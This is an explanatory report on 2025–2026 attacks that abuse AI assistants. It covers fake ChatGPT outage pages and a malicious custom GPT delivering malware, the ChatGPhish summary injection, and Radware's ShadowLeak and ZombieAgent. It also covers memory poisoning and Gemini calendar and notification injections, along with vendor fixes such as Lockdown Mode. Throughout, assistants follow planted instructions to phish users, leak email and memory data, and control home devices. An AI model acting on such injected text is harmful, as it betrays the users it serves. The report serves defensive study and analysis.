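ChatGPT can also display a working web page from code in a conversation. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), by a researcher at Push Security, describes how attackers used this feature to build a page with no visible conversation. A message on the page said that ChatGPT was unavailable because of high traffic and asked visitors to download the desktop app.

The page was at a genuine ChatGPT address. The main clues that a user had made the notice were two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT". Visitors had typically searched for "chatgpt" or a misspelling of it and clicked an advert, so they expected ChatGPT and had little reason to wonder what the buttons meant.

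The download button led to an imitation of OpenAI's download page on another website. To hide the malware from people looking for it, the attackers served a harmless page about virtual reality when an automated security scanner visited that website. Tenable had used the same technique to serve an injection only to ChatGPT's search function.

Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware* identifies the Mac program as Odyssey Stealer, a variant of AMOS. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team analysed the Windows version in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026) and found that it checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, which researchers often use to study malware.

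Push Security detected the page at several of its customers, but Maharaj gives no number of infections. The campaign was still active when the report came out on 29 May, and the report does not mention a response from OpenAI. The attackers used a publishing feature available to any customer. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* points out that they had not broken into OpenAI's systems.

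Maharaj considers the outage notice more worrying than the shared conversations because it lacks their most obvious warning sign, the request to paste a command. A request to download an app during an outage seems more routine.

### "Plus 5.6"

In September 2026, attackers published a custom GPT, OpenAI's term for a custom chatbot, on ChatGPT's website. They named it "Plus 5.6", which resembles the name of a subscription or a new model. People who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw sponsored links to the chatbot.

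When visitors tried to use the chatbot, it said the service was unavailable and gave them a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a page on Google Sites, Google's free website service, that imitated Cloudflare's human verification test. The page asked visitors to prove they were human by pasting a command, which is the best-known form of ClickFix.

The command installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the trojan could record from the microphone and camera, steal data and install more malware.

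A model took part in deceiving the victim here, unlike in the attacks that used stored pages, but it was following its creator's instructions, not an injection. The position of instructions in a model's input does not show whether their author is a criminal, though the model might still detect that the instructions themselves are suspicious.

Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents that stemmed from the Google Sites address, but confirmed that victims came through a custom chatbot in only two of them, according to *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026). Palmer reports at least 40 infections related to the campaign and does not give the smaller figure, so a reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT had led all of the victims to the malware.

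After Huntress reported "Plus 5.6", OpenAI took it offline by 25 September. The attackers then created a second custom chatbot and advertised it to people searching on Google. Zorz found the second chatbot still online on 29 September, but it no longer sent visitors to the malicious page.

### Is an "unverified" notice enough?

Public Artifacts carry the general disclaimer "Content is user-generated and unverified." Huntress reports that Anthropic does not otherwise vet them. ChatGPT displayed a line above the Atlas guide identifying the page as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and "anonymous".

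There is a fair case for such notices, because they are accurate and tell readers that the company did not write the page. Kaspersky thought a careful user would immediately recognise the Atlas guide as somebody else's conversation. It also listed earlier cases in which attackers had put malicious material on Dropbox, Google Docs, GitHub and other services, so the problem is not unique to chatbot companies. A service that lets anyone publish for free could hardly have an employee check every page first.

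The July Artifact carried Anthropic's notice, but at least 29 organisations still fell victim to the campaign. The notice is therefore not sufficient protection, though some visitors may have read it and left. To measure its effect, researchers would have to show similar people the same page with and without it, and none of the companies that investigated these campaigns reports such a test.

The wording of these labels gives reason to doubt that they warned visitors clearly. "User-generated" describes who made the page, but someone looking for a download may not connect that with malware. The line above the Atlas guide could even reassure visitors, because it named ChatGPT as one of the two parties to the conversation. Visitors to the false outage notice had to work out what "Remix with ChatGPT" implied about an error message.

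Attackers also control most of the text around a notice. On the shared Claude conversations, they could choose the title, the instructions and the name "Apple Support". Trend Micro mentions an inline disclaimer on these pages too, but the attackers' text and Claude's genuine address could weaken its effect.

Semon suggested a more specific warning that would tell people who open a shared conversation not to run commands or download anything from it. But the warning would also appear on many legitimate pages where programmers share useful commands, so regular users might learn to ignore it.

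Besides warning readers, a chatbot company can identify the account that published a page and scan the text automatically. Trend Micro recommended that Anthropic look for shared conversations that contain terminal commands or download instructions and receive visitors from paid adverts. Many legitimate conversations contain commands, but few people pay to advertise them, so a company could hold pages that meet both criteria for review without inconveniencing many users.

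Kaspersky's experiment suggests that a model could help with this check, since ChatGPT recognised the danger when asked. But one correct answer is too little evidence to estimate how many malicious pages a model would catch or how many harmless ones it would block. The check would also be harder for the outage notice and the July Artifact, which contained links but no commands. Their download sites could change after the review or show a scanner something harmless, as the site behind the outage notice did. But both pages impersonated the company that hosted them, and a company should recognise a copy of its own download page more easily than its visitors would.

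Search companies share the responsibility because they sold the adverts. Trend Micro asked Google to apply stricter checks to adverts that lead to shared conversations. Outsiders have trouble finding these adverts, but Google and Microsoft have records of which ones they displayed and who paid for them. Maharaj's team captured one but found them hard to reproduce, probably because the attackers limited them to certain places or times. Trend Micro could not directly reproduce the ones it studied.

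Removing pages after a complaint is necessary but often too late. Huntress says these campaigns may last only hours or days before the provider takes the content down. The July Artifact reached its 29 organisations in two days, and the attackers replaced "Plus 5.6" soon after OpenAI removed it. A notice is a reasonable way to tell readers who wrote a page, but it is a poor substitute for checking pages that imitate the company's own products or ask visitors to run commands, particularly when someone is paying to send people to them.

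## Phishing links in ChatGPT's page summaries, 2026

On 29 May 2026, the day Push Security reported the false outage notice, the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, which described a way to put a false notice inside ChatGPT's own answers. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti added text to web pages and asked ChatGPT to summarise them. ChatGPT produced a normal summary followed by a fake security alert with a working link.

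This was an indirect prompt injection and a proof of concept. Permiso ran the tests itself and did not report any real victims.

### How text in an answer becomes a link

A language model produces only text, so ChatGPT's model writes links and images in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary punctuation for formatting. A Markdown link consists of visible words and a web address. The renderer, the software that draws the chat window, displays the words and opens the address when someone clicks them. For an image, the renderer fetches the file from its address and displays it in the answer.

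People need this feature to check an answer against its sources. But in Ahmeti's tests, the renderer displayed a link the same way whether the model had added it to help the user or copied it from a stranger's page.

The other feature involved is the page summary. Ahmeti used Firefox, which has a menu option to summarise the open page with ChatGPT. Firefox passes the page's content, including any planted instructions, to ChatGPT. Permiso does not consider this a Firefox bug and expects the same risk in any browser summariser that displays untrusted links or images without making their source clear.

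### Permiso's tests

Ahmeti took the introductory page of a software project on GitHub and added text about how to lay out a summary, including an account notice at the end. ChatGPT's output summarised the project and ended with a notice that a new device, apparently in Pristina, had been added to the user's account. The notice contained a link and, because it appeared below a genuine summary, looked like a message from ChatGPT.

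In a second version, the answer contained a QR code. Someone using a computer can hover over a link to see its address, and an employer's filter or a password manager may warn about the site. Scanning a code with a phone avoids these checks. Many phones display the address before opening the page, so Permiso's statement that the phone takes the user straight to the attacker's page is slightly too strong.

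A third version used an image to track the user. To display an image, the software has to request it from the server that stores it, and the request can reveal the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time. The attacker would learn that someone had just summarised a particular page in ChatGPT. Permiso thinks this could help an attacker prepare a further attack on a specific person.

Ahmeti then repeated the tests on an ordinary web page about Kosovo, to rule out an effect specific to GitHub, and got the same behaviour. The tests show that the attack could work on two kinds of page. Permiso does not name the model or give the number of attempts, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

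### What the user has to do

The tracking image requires only that the user open the page and ask for a summary. In an interview for TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti called this the most unexpected finding, because people tend to think phishing begins with a click. However, an IP address is worth much less to most criminals than a password. An attacker gets the password only if the user also believes the alert, clicks the link or scans the code, and types the password into the attacker's page.

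ChatGPT already had a safeguard for links and images. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the safeguard targets web addresses that contain private data, like the link Bing Chat built from a user's name. OpenAI's crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, indexes addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT can load an address automatically if it is in this index. Otherwise it has to try another site or warn the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

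This check is poorly suited to stopping ChatGPhish. The planted links and images had fixed addresses, so they contained none of the user's data, and the check would allow any that the crawler had already found. OpenAI acknowledged in January that the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate its visitors.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* warns that third parties may lie to ChatGPT or insert malicious instructions, and advises users to check where a link leads. This is sensible, but someone who thinks ChatGPT has just found a stranger's device on their account may be in too much of a hurry to check. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) recommends requesting summaries only of pages on trusted websites. That would not have helped with the first test, because many programmers trust GitHub,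 where anyone can publish a project.

### The exchange with OpenAI

Ahmeti sent the report to OpenAI on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a company that receives and sorts reports of security flaws for its clients. A reply the next day stated that the report lacked the detail needed to reproduce the problem, and the report's status became "Not Reproducible".

On 1 May, Permiso submitted a revised report with screenshots and fuller steps. The first report's title had mentioned cross-site scripting, a serious flaw in which an attacker's code runs inside a trusted website. The new title mentioned only phishing and data leakage, which is closer to what the published tests show. The revised report was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked a duplicate of a previously reported issue. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published its findings three weeks later. Its timeline does not list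 a reply.

"Duplicate" suggests that someone else had already reported the same or a similar problem, which is indirect evidence that the behaviour was real. It does not show whether OpenAI had accepted the earlier report as a flaw, rejected it or not yet decided. The Hacker News (2026) and eWeek reported Permiso's findings without describing tests of their own.

OpenAI has not made clear publicly whether it regarded ChatGPhish as a flaw. Two days after publication, eWeek inferred from the timeline that OpenAI had not fixed it.

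A report's status on Bugcrowd may not reflect OpenAI's own view. The security company PromptArmor reported a different display problem, in which opening a conversation log on OpenAI's developer website could send data to an attacker. Bugcrowd closed that report as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. OpenAI had not seen the report, but after reading PromptArmor's article, it confirmed the flaw and began fixing it.

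### Radware's shared documents and emails

In January 2026, the security company Radware had reported a related attack on ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes text planted in a shared document and in an email that the assistant reads from the user's mailbox. The document could be a genuine financial report. An attacker with permission to edit it, or access to a colleague's account, would only need to add text meant for the assistant.

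In one demonstration, a user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant followed the planted text and answered with a web page it had generated to resemble an Amazon checkout. The user had to download the page as a file, open it and fill in a form with a password, an address and credit card details. The page then sent the details to a server the researchers controlled.

Radware chose in advance what information the form would collect, but the assistant designed the page to suit the user's request. Someone who asked about banking could have received an imitation of a bank's website. Radware does not explain how a question about headphones led the assistant to read the planted document or email, so it is hard to judge how often this would happen in ordinary use.

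In the other demonstration, the user asked for help with a financial report, and the assistant put personal information into a file. The information included the user's home address, phone number, and usual times for visiting a café and coming home. Radware calls this "one-click" exfiltration, although the user had to click a link to download the file and then open it.

The demonstrations required different amounts of help from the user:

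| Demonstration | What the user does after the answer appears | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking image in a page summary | Nothing | IP address, browser type and time |
| Link in a page summary | Clicks it and enters details on the attacker's site | Whatever the user enters |
| QR code in a page summary | Scans it with a phone and enters details there | Whatever the user enters |
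| Imitation shop | Downloads and opens a file, then fills in a form | Passwords, addresses and card details |
| File of personal information | Downloads and opens the file | Information from the assistant's memory or connected services |

Microsoft received the report on 16 January and told Radware that it had passed the findings to the team responsible for Copilot so that it could take protective action. OpenAI received its report through Bugcrowd on 31 January. On 4 February, Bugcrowd marked it "Not Applicable" after hearing from OpenAI. According to Bugcrowd, OpenAI believed Radware had not shown how the reported issue differed from other cases in which someone persuades a victim to process or open a malicious file. Radware sent a rebuttal and received no further response.

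When Radware tried the attack again later, it no longer worked on either product. Radware takes this as a sign that both companies had blocked it. They may have done so deliberately, but a new model or an unrelated product change could also have stopped the attack, and neither company's reply mentions a completed fix.

In March, OpenAI described a sandbox for small apps that ChatGPT creates and runs. This restricted environment can detect unexpected communication with the outside and ask the user for consent. Radware's files would have avoided this kind of protection because the user downloaded them and opened them outside ChatGPT.

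By October, phishing emails were also targeting assistants. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes examples from the security company Barracuda. One email had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for any assistant that processed the message. Hidden text in another instructed the assistant to list changing a supplier's bank details as an urgent task in its summary. Arntz does not report that any assistant followed the instructions, and notes that email software may remove hidden text before it reaches the model.

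### Do people trust a link more when a chatbot presents it?

Radware argued in its rebuttal that its attack differed from ordinary phishing because the victim starts the conversation and is waiting for an answer, whereas a phishing email arrives unexpectedly. The assistant can also tailor the deception to the task. Radware's published account adds that employers have taught people to suspect unknown senders and misspelled addresses, but not their own assistant.

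These reasons are plausible, but they are predictions about how people behave, and neither Radware nor Permiso reports any test of them. In March, after an earlier project on Copilot's email summaries, Ahmeti described "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's window (Underhill, 2026, *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*), but this was the impression of a researcher who already knew the message was fake.

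Better evidence supports the value of tailoring. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails on 7,700 participants. They searched the web for each person's email address and had a language model write a message based on what they found. The click rate for these personalised emails was almost three times that for generic ones. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details rather than better prose. Each personalised email cost about three cents.

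An assistant that knows the user's current task could presumably personalise a message at least as well. But the participants received emails, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to the same link in a chatbot's answer. To find out, researchers could show the same fake alert to similar groups of people in an email, on a web page or at the end of a chatbot's summary, and compare how many clicked. The chatbot's alert would not necessarily get the most clicks, because a warning about a new device is an odd way to end a summary of a software project, and some people would notice.

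### Security flaw or social engineering?

Whether a misleading link counts as social engineering affects whether a company pays for a report and whether anyone has to repair the product. The argument for calling it social engineering is that anyone who controls a web page can put a phishing link on it directly, ChatGPT cannot guarantee that every site it mentions is honest, and the user still decides whether to click. In Radware's case, OpenAI compared the attack with persuading someone to open a malicious file, an old trick that does not depend on a fault in the program that delivered the file.

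OpenAI's published rules are broadly consistent with this position. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that pays for reports of AI safety problems. It accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text gets a victim's agent to take a harmful action or leak sensitive information in at least 50 percent of attempts. Displaying a link is arguably neither a harmful action nor a leak. The tracking image leaks an IP address, but it is debatable whether that is sensitive enough, and Permiso has not published a success rate to compare with the threshold.

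The original 2023 rules of OpenAI's security programme also excluded social engineering, according to TechTarget. Such exclusions are often meant to stop researchers from deceiving a company's staff, so OpenAI may not have written this one with chatbot answers in mind.

Ahmeti considers the problem a failure to separate trusted from untrusted material. In the interview with TechNadu, Ahmeti accepted that outside text can influence a model but argued that controlling how the output is displayed is the more reliable defence. The renderer could make links from a summarised page look different from the assistant's own, block the page's images from loading automatically, and treat a QR code as the web address it contains.

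Other companies have different criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft counts a prompt injection that steals another user's data as a vulnerability even if the victim has to click, but rates it as important rather than critical. It reserves the critical rating for attacks that require no action from the victim. Microsoft's guidelines also list influence over a model's output among the possible effects of prompt injection.

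Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) records a CVE number for Ahmeti's earlier Copilot finding. The entry describes a flaw that could disclose information as well as support phishing, so it does not establish that Microsoft accepted the same attack OpenAI turned down, or how Microsoft would treat a misleading link alone.

According to SecurityWeek, Google accepts reports of attacks that make phishing possible only if the attacker can insert lasting content that other users see on a Google-branded site, the content isn't labeled as user-created, and the result is convincing. A similar rule at OpenAI would probably exclude ChatGPhish, because the fake alert appears only in the answer to the person who requested the summary.

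The tracking image is the easiest part to classify. It exploits a fairly minor flaw in how ChatGPT handles images, and it isn't social engineering because it works without the user believing or clicking anything.

The phishing link works only if ChatGPT follows a stranger's instruction and presents the result as part of its own answer, and a person then falls for the alert. On the original page, the same link would have appeared under the publisher's name. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's behavior even if users remain just as easy to fool. That is a good reason to treat the problem as a product flaw, even if it deserves a lower severity rating than the theft of someone's mailbox.

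Ahmeti's proposed repair has limits. A model can rewrite what it reads, so the software may have trouble telling which parts of an answer came from the page. Users could also tire of labels on every outside link, and OpenAI reasonably warns that frequent false alarms teach people to click through them. Even without links or images, ChatGPT could still display a false warning in plain text. The warning would be harder to act on without a link, but it would still appear unless the model ignored the planted instruction.

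## Attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini that returned after a repair

ChatGPhish worked only if a person believed a false alert. In other attacks, the assistant itself sent private data to an attacker or operated another app. OpenAI and Google repaired the flaws behind four such attacks before the researchers published the attacks. For each company, the later attack achieved much of what the earlier repair was meant to prevent.

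| Attack | Product | Reported to the company | Repaired | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 |
| Calendar invitations | Gemini | 22 February 2025 | Before publication | August 2025 |
| Phone notifications | Gemini | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

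### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. It searches the web and, if users allow it, reads services such as Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on people who used it for both.

The attacker's email looked like routine office business but also contained instructions for an AI assistant, which a sender could hide in tiny or white text. Nothing happened until the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail. The agent then read the attacker's email, took a name and home address from a message about a new employee, and sent them to the attacker's server. Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail but expected it to work through other connected services, such as Google Drive and Outlook, where it could expose contracts or customer records.

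The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network could not see the request, and the user saw nothing unusual either. Earlier attacks, such as Aim Security's EchoLeak on Microsoft Copilot, had sent data out when the user's computer displayed an image, which creates traffic an employer can monitor.

ShadowLeak worked only if the victim had connected Gmail to Deep Research and asked it to read their email. The claim by Radware's chief technology officer, David Aviv, that the attack required "no user action" is therefore too strong. He also called it "the quintessential zero-click attack", and it does count as zero-click under the definition used here, because those are ordinary uses of the product and the victim never had to open the attacker's email.

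ChatGPT's safeguards stopped Radware's first attempts. The agent recognised direct instructions to send out personal data as malicious, and the researchers rewrote the email several times before it worked. They report a 100 percent success rate in repeated tests of the final method but do not give the number of tests. The figure excludes the earlier emails that failed.

OpenAI repaired the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*, Radware published its findings on 18 September.

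### ZombieAgent

ShadowLeak leaked private data by putting it in a web address. OpenAI responded to such attacks by prohibiting ChatGPT from altering the addresses it receives. Eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported an attack that got around this rule by leaking data without altering any address.

The new attack also exposed more data. Radware's *ZombieAgent* lists data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, along with the user's chat history and the personal details ChatGPT had stored, although most of the demonstrations used Gmail. In one version, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and in another, the victim had to give it a file the attacker had shared.

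Radware also showed how the attack could spread. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to each address. Radware (2026) warned that this could fuel a "worm-like" campaign inside organisations. The attack would spread only through recipients who had also connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and asked ChatGPT about their email.

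Radware again reported a 100 percent success rate without saying how many attempts it made. The evidence is better this time because Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September, four days after Radware first reported it. OpenAI repaired the flaw eleven weeks later. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI barred ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless the links were publicly known.

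This repair was broader than the last because it covered where a link came from as well as whether ChatGPT had changed it. Safe Url, OpenAI's check for private data in web addresses, also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

### Instructions in ChatGPT's memory

A prompt injection normally stops working when the user starts a new conversation. ChatGPT's memory feature removes that limit because it stores information about the user, such as a job or a medical condition, and makes it available to the model in later conversations. If an attacker gets an instruction into that memory, the model can receive it again every time the user writes.

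In Radware's test, the user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT once. ChatGPT saved the attacker's instructions as memories and from then on carried out the attacker's task before answering each message. It also saved any sensitive information the user mentioned, which gave the attacker more to steal. Starting a new chat did not stop the attack, and deleting the file would not have stopped it either, because the instructions were now saved in ChatGPT's memory. The user would have had to delete those memories, but had no obvious reason to look for them.

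Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated the same idea in a mock application in 2023. By 2025, OpenAI had tried to prevent such attacks by keeping memory and connected services apart within a conversation, but Radware found a gap in the separation. Tenable, which studied different flaws, also reported attacks on ChatGPT that persisted.

A poisoned memory can do harm without sending any data out. Radware changed a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave misleading and potentially harmful medical advice. Restrictions on links would not prevent this, because the false information reaches the user through an ordinary answer.

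### Lockdown Mode

On 20 February 2026, OpenAI fixed another leak. The security company Check Point had found that a single malicious prompt could expose a user's messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the leak.

A week earlier, OpenAI had introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off many of the features an attacker could use to get data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and unnecessary for most users. OpenAI at first offered it only to organisations, then began offering it to personal accounts in June.

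With the setting on, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages and makes no live requests to the sites. It may not show images in ordinary answers, and it cannot download files. The setting also disables Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user. Personal accounts lose live access to many connected services. In workplaces, administrators choose which connected apps remain available, so the protection there depends partly on their choices.

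The restrictions are deterministic, meaning that ordinary software enforces them the same way every time. Willison (2026) considers this a strength, because the decision to allow a request does not depend on an AI system that an attacker might persuade. Lockdown Mode removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out, but the assistant can still see private data and read strangers' text. Willison also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that the mode makes ChatGPT less useful, but considered the trade-off worthwhile for people at higher risk.

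OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting does not keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, so an instruction in an uploaded file or a saved web page can still make an answer wrong. The mode also does not change ChatGPT's memory, so it would not have corrected the false medical history in Radware's test. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode stops every leak.

OpenAI's description of the danger has changed too. When the mode became available for personal accounts, The Decoder quoted an OpenAI help page stating that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". By October, the page described prompt injection as "a known security risk" and no longer included the earlier statement.

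TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode that could expose a user's data. OpenAI had repaired the flaw on 18 September, according to Song (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. Deterministic rules behave predictably but can still leave gaps, and this one was in ChatGPT's display software, not in its model.

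### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Google's Gemini can read a user's email and calendar, and on an Android phone it can also open apps and control household devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) examined how an attacker could exploit these abilities by sending a calendar invitation. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, although some calendar settings would keep out invitations from strangers.

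The researchers put instructions for Gemini in the title of a meeting. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title along with the rest of the calendar. Some harmful actions began only after the user sent another ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant. Gemini then opened the windows of an apartment, switched on a boiler, or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. The researchers also started attacks from emails. They ran all the tests on their own accounts.

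*Invitation Is All You Need* covers 14 scenarios. For disinformation through Gemini's long-term memory, the researchers relied on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger. They also say their email attack could be developed into a self-spreading worm. They rated each scenario's risk by combining its likelihood with its worst effect on the user's money, safety, privacy or daily life, then estimated how far a set of additional defences would reduce that risk.

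| Scenarios | Risk without those defences | Estimated risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading as a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages, switching on a boiler, switching on lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
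| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios were therefore high or worse. That is 71 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 73.

The ratings depend heavily on the definition of "likelihood". Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from a security standard for cars and scored six factors, including the equipment, skill and time an attacker would need. An average of at least 2.4 out of 3 counted as "very likely". Almost every scenario reached that threshold, because each required little more than a laptop and an invitation. The score measures how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out.

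Google asked for 90 days to prepare a repair. It then required users to confirm more kinds of sensitive action, improved its detection of suspicious links, and added a classifier, a program meant to detect malicious instructions in what Gemini reads. Google tested the changes by repeating the researchers' attacks and many variations of them. In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had opened real windows in tests that affected only themselves.

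### The return through phone notifications

Or Yair, one of the three researchers and a team leader at the security company SafeBreach, then looked for a way around Google's changes. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks that arrived in phone notifications instead of calendar invitations. Any app that can show a message on an Android phone could deliver an attack, including WhatsApp, Slack and text messaging. The victim had to ask Gemini's voice assistant to read out the notifications, which people often do while driving.

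Google's repair blocked the old attack. When Yair hid an instruction to open a window after the user's next reply, Gemini refused every time. Yair eventually found that an attacker could manipulate the conversation so that Gemini's safeguards treated the user's answer to a seemingly harmless question as agreement to an action. He called this "fake context alignment".

With it, Yair could again operate windows, lights and a boiler, find the victim's approximate location, and start a Zoom video stream. The Zoom test was partly a simulation, since he configured the phone to treat his own computer as SafeBreach's website. He could also make Gemini read out a false message as though it came from one of the victim's contacts, without knowing any contact's name in advance.

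*Invitation Is All You Need* included the theft of emails and meeting titles, which left the phone inside a web address. This theft is among the harms missing from SafeBreach's account of what returned. Yair found that Gemini now apparently refused to open addresses with extra data attached, so Google's change to links may have stopped the theft even though other attacks came back. Yair does not report testing this theft specifically.

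In the earlier project, the researchers had failed to get Gemini to save anything permanently to its memory, and Yair suspected that a stricter check protected that feature. With the new method, Gemini stored a false name for the user, and in another test it scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every evening at eight. This memory belongs to the user's Google account, so an attack through a phone could also affect Gemini on the same person's computer or smart speaker.

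SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attacks in the wild.

### Repairing a route and repairing a cause

A company can block one way of carrying out an attack, such as adding private data to a web address, without removing the cause. ChatGPT and Gemini still process trusted and untrusted text in one sequence after such a repair, so variations of the attack may still work. Parameterised queries, by contrast, remove the cause of SQL injection, so no variation of that attack can work.

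Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* (2026) compares OpenAI's repair of ShadowLeak to a new highway guardrail that protects compact cars but not larger vehicles. The comparison fits because the rule about altering addresses targeted the attack that OpenAI had seen. It also explains how OpenAI and its critics can give opposite accounts of the same events and both be right, since OpenAI did repair ShadowLeak but ChatGPT remained open to theft by email.

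A middle option between these extremes is to leave the model open to injection but remove its ability to do a particular kind of harm. Lockdown Mode does this for leaks. It can stop attacks that nobody has invented yet if they depend on a feature that the mode switches off. But an assistant without live web access or Deep Research is considerably less useful, so OpenAI does not impose the mode on everyone.

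Asking the user for permission has fewer drawbacks, but the permission has to be genuine. Yair's attack worked because Gemini's safeguards inferred consent from a conversation that the attacker could influence. A button that named the window and that only the phone's own software could display would probably have been harder to fake. It would also have required a driver to look at the screen.

SafeBreach argues that companies should go beyond "localized mitigations", because an attacker only needs to appear legitimate to a model that takes all its instructions through one channel. The diagnosis is sound, but SafeBreach does not propose a design to replace that channel, and until someone builds one, companies will have to keep fixing individual attack routes.

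### Do layered defences raise the attacker's cost?

OpenAI calls its approach "defense-in-depth", and Google calls its own "multi-layered". Both combine models trained to resist injection with classifiers, restrictions on links and requests for confirmation. Neither company claims that any single layer is enough. They argue that an attacker must get past all of them, which takes more time and skill and makes the attack more likely to fail.

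The researchers' experience supports this. Radware's first emails to Deep Research failed. In early 2025, an attacker who wanted to open windows through Gemini needed only a suitably worded invitation. Google's changes completely defeated that form of the attack, and *Fake Context Alignment* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Yair spent months trying to break Gemini again.

Nassi and colleagues had predicted a larger increase, estimating that with all their proposed defences in place, an attacker would need advanced knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and possibly several months. Yair describes working out Google's safeguard by trial and error and mentions no such equipment. Yair's account is a reason to treat the lower risk ratings from Nassi's team with caution, though it doesn't refute their estimate, since Google did not adopt exactly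 the defences they proposed.

Most of the work also falls on whoever finds the method. Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach more victims by sending the same invitation to more people, and a criminal who obtained a working text would not need to repeat the research. OpenAI and Google, however, can change their servers for everyone at once, which can make months of an attacker's work useless in a day. To do that, they must first learn of the attack. Researchers reported all four of these attacks, but a thief using ShadowLeak would have had every reason to keep quiet, and the victim's computer would have shown no trace of the theft.

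## Customer-service chatbots turned against customers

Unlike ChatGPT or Gemini, the chatbot on a shop's or town council's website usually has no single owner who can fix all of it. The shop or council writes the instructions, a plugin maker supplies the software that connects the chatbot to the site, and a company such as OpenAI supplies the model. A mistake by any of the three can enable an attack, and the victim may be a customer.

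### Seventeen plugins on 10,417 websites

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins, which are add-ons that let website owners add a chatbot without programming it. The chatbots run on commercial language models. Seven of the plugins work with WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and ten work with any site.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara searched the WordPress marketplace and got 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, did not run a language-model chatbot, did not work in their test setup, or could not use the website's own data. They found the other ten through search engines and comparison articles. They left out larger services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to these problems, so the study covers the cheaper end of the market.

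The team searched for traces of the plugins in the code of web pages in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of pages from 38.3 million domains. They found 10,417 sites with the plugins, including those of local governments, universities, charities and international airports. By April 2025 the number had reached 17,474.

These figures count websites that contain a plugin, whether or not it still works. When the researchers visited 200 random sites from this group, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. In 13 cases, the owner's OpenAI account had run out of credit. Owners who have not noticed that their chatbot has stopped working seem unlikely to notice an attack on it.

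### A conversation the visitor can rewrite

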